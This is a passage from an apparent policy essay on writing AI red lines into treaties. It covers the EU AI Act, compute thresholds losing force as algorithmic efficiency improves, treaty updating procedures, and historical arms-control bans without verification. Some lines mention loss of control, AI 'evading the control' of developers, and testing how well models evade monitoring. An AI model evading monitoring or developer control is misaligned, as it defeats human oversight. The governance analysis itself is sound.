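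For the general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice similarly makes the law more specific. The Act's term "systemic risk" is very broad, but the code names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it is complying with the Act.

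Most of this system was new and barely used in 2026. The bans took effect 18 months before the rules on enforcing them, and in May 2026 some countries were still choosing their regulators. Governments told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. Article 5 therefore shows that 27 countries can agree on definitions and make them law, but it does not yet show that those definitions can withstand a strong legal challenge from a company.

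### From domestic law to a treaty

A rough threshold does little damage in a reporting law. If California's 10²⁶ figure covers a harmless model, its developer has to publish some documents, and the maximum penalty for not doing so is $1 million per violation. If a treaty banned training above the same figure, a country might have to give up a valuable model because of a poor estimate. Governments would have good reason to demand a more precise threshold in a ban, or at least a quick way to correct mistakes.

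Article 5 is a partial answer to this objection because it contains real bans. But they mostly prohibit selling or using AI for particular purposes, and a government or company sacrifices far less by giving up social scoring than by giving up its most capable model.

Courts are a bigger difference between domestic laws and treaties. A legislature can leave a word like "reasonable" or "material" undefined because a judge will eventually decide what it means, and the losing side has to accept the decision. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and the United States, China and Russia have not given it general consent. States can create a special tribunal in a treaty, but it may stop working, as the World Trade Organization's appeals body did in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

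A treaty could instead give the job to an expert committee, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft. This would work for technical questions, such as how to count compute for a model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, but less well if a great power accused of building a forbidden system disputed the committee's interpretation.

Domestic lawmakers also avoided regulating governments, which are the hardest to regulate. The three state laws exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A red line on nuclear launch or AI cyberweapons would have to cover those activities. The definitions could stay the same, but they would then apply to the governments writing them as well as to others.

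The spread of the definitions is more encouraging. The consultancy MultiState, in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. Under Article 2 (see Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. American and Chinese developers that want European customers therefore have to work with its definitions, even if their governments never sign a treaty. Negotiators could start from existing definitions, as the Council of Europe's drafters did when they borrowed the OECD's definition of AI.

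### How much of the claim survives

Legislators have defined the most advanced models by their compute, catastrophes by their size, and forbidden practices by their purpose and foreseeable results, so the broad claim that the relevant terms cannot be defined in law is wrong. A treaty that required governments to make developers report large training runs and serious incidents could copy most of its definitions from California's SB 53. A treaty banning particular uses could follow Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

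The claim is still reasonable for bans on capabilities. None of these laws sets a measurable level of capability at which a model becomes illegal. The American states let developers set their own thresholds, the EU compares each model with the best existing ones, and New York's attempt at a general ban relied on the word "unreasonable". All three state laws use the phrase "evading the control" of a developer without defining it, so a regulator would have to decide whether it includes an agent that ignores one instruction or only one that escapes to another company's computers.

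The laws do not show that a capability threshold is impossible to write. Legislators may have left the threshold to companies because they did not know where to set it, or because a public limit would have provoked more opposition from the industry. Either way, negotiators who wanted to ban a capability would have no tested legal definition to copy.

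## What happens to a definition when the technology changes

A definition that fits a technology when negotiators write it may fit badly a few years later. It may stop covering what they feared because people have found another way to do it, or start covering harmless things because something once rare has become common. James Lewis had this problem in mind when he argued that AI was too poorly understood for "durable thresholds". The problem is serious for compute thresholds, which can fail in both ways at once, but much less so for a ban on a particular use of AI.

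### Gas shells and gas cylinders

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments banned poison gas shells before any army had an effective one. Under the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, they agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could argue that it had kept to the text. It could also defend shells that scattered both an irritant and shrapnel, on the grounds that spreading gas was not their sole object.

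The loophole probably did not cause the attack. Germany was short of shells, and cylinders released far more gas at once. The 1899 conference had also banned poison and poisoned weapons, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the gas declaration as one application of that older rule. By 1916 both sides were firing shells filled with gas, which the declaration plainly prohibited. Better wording would have removed Germany's excuse but might not have prevented the use of gas.

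The delegates chose more durable words for attacks from the air. They banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", according to Chest of Books' *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*. That wording covered aeroplanes, although the Wright brothers did not fly one until four years later.

### How quickly a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold has the same weakness as the word "projectile". It describes one route to a result, and developers keep finding cheaper routes.

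Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms, b:

C = k ln F + b

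k measures how much capability rises with compute. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The compute it needs will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months, and below the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues after about two years and seven months.

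Other estimates give different rates. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the improvement at about threefold a year. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed for a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

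| Yearly improvement | Basis | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 years 5 months |
| 3-fold | *International AI Safety Report* | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
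| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, top of their range | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The low end of Ho and colleagues' range is no improvement. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, because they had only three families of models to estimate it from. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains why it may not in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In a hypothetical example, a new technique might save almost nothing in a small training run but make a large one four times as efficient. If many techniques work like that, the compute needed for a capability would fall quickly from 10²⁶, then more slowly as it got lower.

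Efficiency gains would weaken the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At half speed, a cluster of that size performs about 5 × 10²³ operations a year. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year at every scale, in about three years the cluster could run for a year and reproduce a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes more generally that inspectors must monitor more and more hardware over time, or a great deal from the beginning. The draft treaty's restrictions on research would also keep its limits effective for longer by slowing efficiency gains.

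By December 2026, the most common threshold in American law, 10²⁶ training operations, was visibly out of date. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore fall outside the definition of a frontier model that California, New York and Illinois share. The states' laws still cover Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold.

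backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If the next dangerous capability appears only in models trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold will still catch the first developer to reach it. It will miss those who reproduce the capability more cheaply a year or two later.

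### When a threshold catches too much

The opposite complaint is also common. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it, a start-up with an unremarkable model may eventually cross a threshold that only the richest laboratories could once reach. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this risk "scope creep".

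Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicts the reverse for the same law, that it will miss equally powerful models trained with less compute. Both predictions can be right. Lawmakers have to raise the compute threshold as the frontier moves if they want to regulate only the few most advanced models, but lower it as efficiency improves if they want to regulate every model that can help design a pathogen. Negotiators therefore need to agree on a threshold's purpose before they can agree on whether to raise or lower it.

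Changing the measure doesn't remove the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, much as a ban on gas shells leaves an army free to release gas from cylinders. Kaplan preferred to combine tests of finished models with evidence of how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research.

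### How treaties keep their rules up to date

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes its lists of chemicals easier to change than its main text. One opposing vote defeats an amendment to the main text. For a technical change to the lists, the convention's executive council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends the change, the change passes unless a party objects within another 90 days. If a party objects, all the parties decide, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice of the approval.

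The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after the novichok attack in England in March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition that October, and Russia made a rival proposal. The parties adopted additions from both proposals in November 2019, and these took effect in June 2020. A Soviet chemist had revealed the novichok programme in 1992, so most of the delay came before anyone made a proposal. The convention's general purpose criterion covered the agents before they were listed.

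The Montreal Protocol has a stronger procedure. The parties can "adjust" the schedule for phasing out a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the new schedule binds every party, including any that voted against it. If consensus fails, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, with majorities among both developing and industrialised countries. In 1992 the parties used this procedure to move the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

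The review conferences that interpret the Biological Weapons Convention by consensus meet only about every five years.

An expiry clause forces governments to reconsider a rule, but if they can't agree, the rule lapses. The ban on bombing from balloons lasted only five years. Governments renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany and Russia were no longer willing to sign. The renewal was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met.

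Governments can also delegate updates to a specialised body. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. But a country can announce that it will not follow a standard, which would defeat the purpose of a red line. The EU went further for its AI compute threshold by letting the European Commission change the number unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline.

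The next table compares these procedures with the pace of AI. The last column is based on the assumption that efficiency improves sixfold every year, which is least certain over the longest period.

| Procedure | Agreement needed | Time | Fall in compute needed for a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU change to its compute threshold | Commission, if Parliament and governments do not object | 3 to 6 months after adoption | 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold |
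| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Two-thirds, with majorities in both groups | At least a year from proposal | 6-fold or more |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, novichok additions | Two-thirds, though the parties reached consensus | 20 months from proposal | About 20-fold |
| Montreal Protocol amendment of 2016, on hydrofluorocarbons | Ratification by each country it binds | 26 months from adoption | About 50-fold |
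| Biological Weapons Convention review | Consensus | About five years between conferences | About 7,800-fold |

Only the EU's procedure is clearly fast enough, and it operates among governments that already share a parliament and a court. A treaty could avoid repeated votes by lowering its threshold automatically each year, but negotiators might choose the wrong rate. If the threshold fell sixfold a year while efficiency improved only threefold, after two years it would be four times stricter than they had intended.

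### Whether a moving target is a reason to wait

One version of the technical explanation, that governments were right to wait because AI changes too fast for any treaty definition to last, has little force against bans on uses. A ban on letting AI authorise a nuclear launch will mean much the same when models are a thousand times more efficient.

The argument is much stronger when applied to a fixed capability or compute limit. But unless progress had slowed by 2028, a threshold adopted then would go out of date as quickly as one adopted in 2026, so waiting would not make it last longer. Waiting could help if researchers were about to find a better measure, but the disagreement over pretraining loss suggests that they were still looking for one in late 2026.

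GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench poor rules and acting late may leave people exposed to serious risks. A poorly chosen number in a definition does less lasting harm if governments can replace it quickly, so the speed of AI progress is a better argument for an updating procedure than for having no treaty.

### Who would control the updates

Governments may accept this reasoning and still refuse an updating procedure, because it would commit them to obligations they cannot read in advance. A country might sign a treaty that permitted all its current models and find two years later that a vote had banned its best one. Requiring consensus or ratification for each update would protect the country from this, but both are slow.

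Even California's legislators were reluctant to let others update a definition. *SB 1047*, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model by regulation every year. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. By September, the bill only let a state department advise the legislature. The department's first advice is due by 1 January 2027, 15 months after the governor signed the law, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in that time.

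The United States and China would have more reason for caution, because each would expect the other to seek updates that hurt its rival. American officials had also rejected centralised control of AI in principle, which rules out a strong technical body however good its methods. The technical and political explanations overlap here, because rapid progress makes frequent updates necessary but governments that distrust each other are unwilling to let others decide on them.

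Negotiators could reduce the conflict by writing a schedule of falling limits into the treaty and requiring both American and Chinese consent to change it. The limits would sometimes be wrong, and the two countries might fail to agree on a correction. But each government would know every future limit before signing, so it could no longer object that others might tighten the rules without its consent.

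## Arms control treaties concluded without verification

Between 1925 and 1995, governments concluded at least four weapons bans with no routine inspections of the banned weapons: the Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare, the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) and a protocol on blinding lasers. All four are still in force. Verification is therefore not necessary for every treaty, contrary to the other half of the technical explanation, which is that governments will not accept a ban unless they can check that others are obeying it. But most of the four bans required their parties to give up little, which weakens them as precedents for an AI treaty.

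### Poison gas

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. It is barely a page long and had 146 parties in April 2025 (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). It bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", similar materials and bacteriological methods of warfare. It does not ban making or stockpiling these weapons, and it provides for no inspectors or complaint procedure.

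A ban on use needs less checking than a ban on possession, because soldiers usually notice a gas attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Geneva Protocol would no longer bind them if their enemies broke it. For these countries the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first. They also kept stockpiles so they could retaliate, which gave other countries a reason not to use gas first either.

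Gas was a useful weapon even when it killed few people, because it forced troops to fight in masks, which made it harder to see, breathe and aim. The protocol is therefore the best of the four examples of states restraining a valuable weapon without verification.

The Geneva Protocol's record is mixed. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a US government paper, lists three users of lethal gas after the First World War: Italy in Abyssinia, Japan in China and Egypt in Yemen. Japan had signed the protocol but not ratified it. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, though both were parties to the protocol. But in the Second World War, Germany never used gas on the battlefield against powers that could retaliate with it. Most victims of gas warfare had little or no gas of their own, which suggests that fear of retaliation restrained governments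 more than the protocol did.

Japan spread plague in China in the early 1940s, and American investigators questioned the scientists responsible after the war. Yet the 1969 paper also states that, as far as was known, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times. A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that none happened when an attack can pass for a natural outbreak and no independent body is responsible for investigating.

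### The dispute over tear gas

The parties to the Geneva Protocol disagreed for decades about whether "other gases" included tear gas. In 1930 Britain said it did. In 1966 Hungary accused the United States at the UN of violating the protocol by using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the Americans replied that the protocol did not cover nontoxic gases or herbicides, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. In December 1969 the General Assembly voted 80 to 3 for a resolution taking the broad view. Two months later the British foreign secretary told Parliament that tear gas was still covered but that CS, a newer type of tear gas, was not, because it was harmless to people. FAS records that Japan also took a narrow view when it ratified the protocol in 1970.

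The dispute over tear gas and herbicides delayed American membership. The United States had proposed the protocol in 1925, but the Senate had not voted on it when the Nixon administration resubmitted it in August 1970. The administration attached an understanding that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which the State Department (1970) did not propose to communicate formally to the other parties. Senators objected to this narrow reading. In December 1974 Elliot Richardson, a former defense secretary, wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the question had held up ratification in recent years (Richardson 1974). The United States ratified the protocol the following month, after President Gerald Ford renounced most battlefield uses of tear gas.

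The dispute over tear gas is evidence that an open term can delay a treaty. But everyone knew what tear gas was, and the obstacle was that the American government wanted to keep using it. Ratification became possible when the government gave up most of those uses, not because lawyers improved the wording. The Geneva Protocol had operated for 65 years without settling the point when the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned tear gas "as a method of warfare" and left police free to use it.

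### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids the parties to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on the moon or station them in space in any other way. The treaty defines neither weapons of mass destruction nor the boundary of outer space. Governments have discussed the boundary at the UN since the 1960s without agreeing on one, although many specialists put it at about 100 kilometres.

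The missing boundary has had little effect on the weapons ban. A satellite has to fly well above 100 kilometres to stay in orbit for long, so it is in space under any plausible definition. A ballistic missile also passes through space but does not go into orbit.

The Soviet Union was developing a missile that would send a warhead onto an orbital path and bring it down before it had gone once around the Earth. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the Soviet programme and said it did not violate the ban because the weapon would not complete an orbit. The United States could have used the ambiguity of the word "orbit" to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation, but it chose a reading that kept the new treaty intact.

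The parties may visit one another's installations on the moon, on a reciprocal basis, and may ask to watch launches. They have no right to inspect a satellite or its payload before launch. Governments can track satellites from the ground, but they cannot reliably determine from tracking whether one carries a warhead.

The superpowers could tolerate this because a bomb in orbit had few advantages over a missile on the ground. It was expensive and hard to maintain, and its orbit usually kept it out of reach of its target. A country that secretly put a few in orbit would have gained little against an opponent with hundreds of missiles.

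No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In 2024, however, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that it might place in orbit. Russia denied this, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the 1967 ban. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once, and armies depend on satellites far more now than they did in 1967. If the American account is right, the ban came under strain when the forbidden weapon became more useful, although the treaty's text and the means of checking compliance had not changed.

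### Weather and earthquakes as weapons

ENMOD, which opened for signature in 1977, bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes if the effects on another party are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators defined these terms in separate understandings. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

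The word "or" matters as much as these definitions, because an attack is illegal if it meets any one of the three tests. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, uses nearly identical words but protects the environment in war only from damage that is widespread, long-term and severe, so an attack must meet all three tests. Its negotiators also gave the words very different meanings, and generally understood "long-term" to mean decades.

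ENMOD's thresholds leave small attacks outside the ban. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to prolong the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. An operation that large would probably have met at least one threshold, but a few days of extra rain over a single valley might not have met any.

A party that suspects a violation can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. No party is known to have used either procedure.

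The United States renounced environmental warfare in 1972, five years before the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). Its cloud seeding had produced uncertain results, and nobody knew how to cause an earthquake or steer a hurricane. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count ENMOD as a success and think that some environmental weapons would have had military value. They may be right about weapons that worked, but most of the weapons governments gave up did not exist. The absence of known violations is also hard to interpret, because victims might mistake a successful attack for bad weather.

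### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or one of several. The protocol does not ban developing or owning them.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons defines blindness precisely, as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that leaves a person with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. It defines the weapon's purpose much less exactly. An army may use a powerful laser to measure distances or disable optical equipment even if the laser sometimes blinds a soldier. To show a violation, an accuser would have to prove that the designers intended the laser to blind people, and the protocol provides no inspections to establish this.

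The blinding lasers that governments gave up were feasible weapons. A Chinese company was marketing one that could damage eyes at a range of a few kilometres, and the US Army was developing another, which it cancelled the month the protocol was adopted. The protocol let governments keep range-finders, lasers for guiding bombs and "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's success partly to its narrowness, since armies could get much the same battlefield effect with a legal weapon.

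According to Scharre and Lamberth, no army has fielded a blinding laser, although many could build one. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. China denied it. Even if the complaint was accurate, minor injuries would not show that the laser was designed to cause permanent blindness.

### How often treaties provide for monitoring

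Four examples cannot show whether unverified treaties are common. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos built a dataset for such questions from a random sample of agreements in the UN Treaty Series. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010), an early analysis, examined 235 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. At least two trained people coded each agreement independently and resolved disagreements by rereading the text.

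| Subject | Agreements | With a monitoring system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Agricultural commodities | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Investment | 42 | 29 | 69% |
| Human rights | 43 | 25 | 58% |
| Other security | 38 | 21 | 55% |
| Environment | 41 | 20 | 49% |
| Finance | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| Monetary matters | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 235 | 134 | 57% |

*Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 60% of agreements overall provide for monitoring, compared with 89% of disarmament agreements, a share it calls "astonishingly high". The 89% seems to support the view that states rarely disarm without verification, but it is based on only nine treaties. If one more had lacked monitoring, the share would have been 78%.

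"Monitoring" is also much broader than verification. It includes reports that governments write about themselves and systems that act only on complaints. Of the eight disarmament agreements with monitoring, two relied on complaints alone, so the share of disarmament treaties with real verification must be lower than 89%. ENMOD would probably count as monitored under this definition, because a party can take a complaint to a committee or the Security Council, even though nobody routinely checks compliance.

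However, 83% of the security agreements that expressly provided for collecting data on compliance used on-site inspections, while none of the economic agreements did.

Koremenos and Raustiala also tested what makes states include monitoring. A separate group of coders judged whether governments would find it hard to tell if others were cooperating. In the statistical model, this difficulty raised the predicted chance of a monitoring system from 44% to 92% when states had no other incentive to cheat, and from 47% to 85% when they had one. The number of parties had a much smaller effect.

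These results suggest that governments add monitoring when they cannot otherwise see what others are doing. But Koremenos and Raustiala called the tests very preliminary, and the model correctly classified only 59.5% of the agreements, when guessing that every agreement had monitoring would have been right about 57% of the time.

The bigger problem is that the sample contains only agreements that governments concluded. If a lack of verification prevented a treaty, that treaty is not in the UN's collection. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, argues that states often will not ratify an agreement that lacks the right provisions, and the book has an appendix on this selection problem. The data can show how governments design the treaties they conclude, but not how many treaties failed for lack of monitoring.

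### Clear lines and visible violations

Scharre and Lamberth summarize 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They classify six as failures and three as short-lived, and judge most of the others at least partly successful.

They conclude that a ban's success depends most on the weapon's military value, and that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. Clear limits also help. Complete bans, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, have generally lasted better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances but not others. Between the world wars, for example, governments agreed that submarines should warn merchant ships before attacking and provide for the safety of the ships' crews. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, so the rule collapsed in the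 Second World War.

The failure of the submarine rule is evidence against blaming either missing definitions or missing verification. Submarines were easy to define, and the sinking of a merchant ship was hard to hide. Governments broke the rule because they gained from doing so and because obeying it was dangerous. Inspections could not have changed either reason.

A treaty can draw a clear line with a complicated definition. States that join the cluster munitions treaty promise never to use such weapons, but the treaty's definition excludes some weapons that scatter explosives. One exception covers munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms, able to detect a single target and fitted with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Australia made sure the treaty would let it keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.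 Scharre and Lamberth think such detail is practical for existing weapons but risky for new ones, whose development is hard to predict. They prefer a rule for new weapons based on the weapon's intended effect, like the one for blinding lasers.

They find that states need some way to observe whether others comply, but not necessarily a formal verification system. They cite the Geneva Protocol, the CCW and the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as agreements without such a system. However, their summary table does not record which agreements had verification, so readers cannot compare success rates with and without it. The table also includes few proposals that failed during negotiation.

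Governments sometimes choose weak verification to protect military secrets, even when a rival offers more. In the talks on the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, the Soviet Union proposed opening all seabed installations to inspection. The United States refused, arguing that a nuclear installation would be too large to conceal easily. Inspections would also have exposed its non-nuclear military equipment. The two countries settled for observing each other's activities.

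### What the parties gave up

Verification was less important for these four bans partly because governments gave up little by accepting them. Bombs in orbit were inferior to missiles, environmental weapons barely worked, and blinding lasers had legal substitutes. Gas was more useful, but the Geneva Protocol let governments keep it for retaliation. Apart from the Outer Space Treaty, the bans also mainly restrict the use of weapons, which is usually easier to notice than secret development.

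Koremenos and Raustiala point out that states often negotiate "shallow" agreements, which require little more of them than they would have done anyway. Such agreements are easy to comply with, so a good compliance record does not show that they restrained anyone. The renunciation of environmental warfare before ENMOD fits this description well, but the Geneva Protocol fits it less well because several governments had large gas stockpiles and military reasons to use them.

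In 1974 Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked senators to approve the Biological Weapons Convention despite its limited verifiability. In the *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he said this should not be "misconstrued as a precedent" for agreements without the same special conditions. The United States had already given up biological weapons, so the treaty bound other countries to do the same.

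The precedents therefore show that states sometimes accept a ban without verification. But none of the four cases involved a weapon that was at once decisive, easy to develop in secret and impossible to answer in kind, so they do not show whether a government would accept such a ban on advanced AI if it believed that AI had all three features.

How relevant these treaties are to AI depends on the red line. Koremenos and Raustiala expect governments to rely on their own observation when violations are widely visible, on complaints when the victims know about them, and on regular inspections when they are secret. Their example of a secret violation is a chemical weapons plant. A ban on AI systems that impersonate people resembles the second case, since victims can complain once they discover the deception. A ban on training a model above a certain size is closer to the third, because a violation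 could go unnoticed outside the data centre.

Scher and colleagues make verification central to their draft treaty because they expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects. The draft includes special arrangements for the United States and China to gather evidence independently. Scharre and Lamberth likewise expect that states would need new ways to check compliance before they felt comfortable restraining their own military AI. Both expectations are consistent with the history of unverified treaties, because a government can rely on trust or retaliation for one red line and still insist on inspectors for another.

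## Why the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, but it gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories. Declassified American documents show that officials knew they could not detect violations and supported the treaty anyway. They had already decided to give up biological weapons, doubted that they were much use in war, and did not want foreign inspectors in American laboratories. The Soviet Union then violated the treaty on a huge scale, so both supporters and critics of AI red lines now cite the convention as evidence.

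### Giving up the weapon first

In 1969 the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of American chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, from its Office of the Historian, summarises the documents that followed. The review was mainly about which weapons to keep, and officials considered a treaty only late in the process. Minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019) show that in October senior officials sent the draft report back for corrections, including adding Britain's proposed ban on biological weapons as an issue to decide.

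The finished report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, describes a small biological arsenal. The United States had eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles equipped to carry germs and no large stock of powdered agents. The whole programme cost about $36 million a year. Germs need time to incubate, so they were of little use to an army that wanted quick results. Some could also spread well beyond the target.

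U.S. officials disagreed about whether to keep biological weapons. Some thought the weapons might deter an enemy or protect the country against a technological surprise. Others argued that the United States did not need lethal germs to deter a germ attack. In the report's section on chemical weapons, they listed "a whole range of nuclear weapons" among the other deterrents, though they did not name an alternative when discussing biological weapons. William Safire, a speechwriter for President Richard Nixon, later recalled Nixon saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

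On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In the formal decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), he also told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two subjects separately.

After the announcement, officials disagreed about whether toxins met the definition of biological weapons. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but chemists can synthesise some of them. Nixon settled the question in February 1970 by renouncing toxins too.

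### The verification objection in 1969

In 1968 Britain suggested that governments ban biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons for later. On 10 July 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley presented a draft treaty in Geneva. He told Parliament that it would ban the production and possession of biological agents for warfare as well as their use, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

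The main objection to this draft, which American officials wrote down four months later, was that it had no provision for on-site inspection and that "violations could not be detected by unilateral means alone". They also worried that accepting one unverifiable ban would make it harder to refuse others. Their reasoning is close to the modern argument that governments cannot accept red lines for AI until they can check compliance.

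Supporters of the treaty argued that it could hardly make the United States less safe if the country was giving up its biological weapons anyway. If the Soviet Union secretly kept its own, the United States would face a Soviet arsenal without having one itself, but that would be equally true without a treaty. The United States would gain if the treaty persuaded even a few other countries to stay out of germ warfare. The main drawback was losing the freedom to rearm, but the British draft had an escape clause.

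This argument did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union or knowing what it was doing. The 1969 report calls American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons "much less firm" than on chemical ones, although the intelligence agencies agreed that Moscow had everything it needed to build biological weapons. In early 1971, officials wrote in the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) that they could not confidently estimate the size or composition of the Soviet stockpile of chemical and biological agents, but they still recommended that the United States keep working for adoption of the British draft.

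### The Soviet change of position

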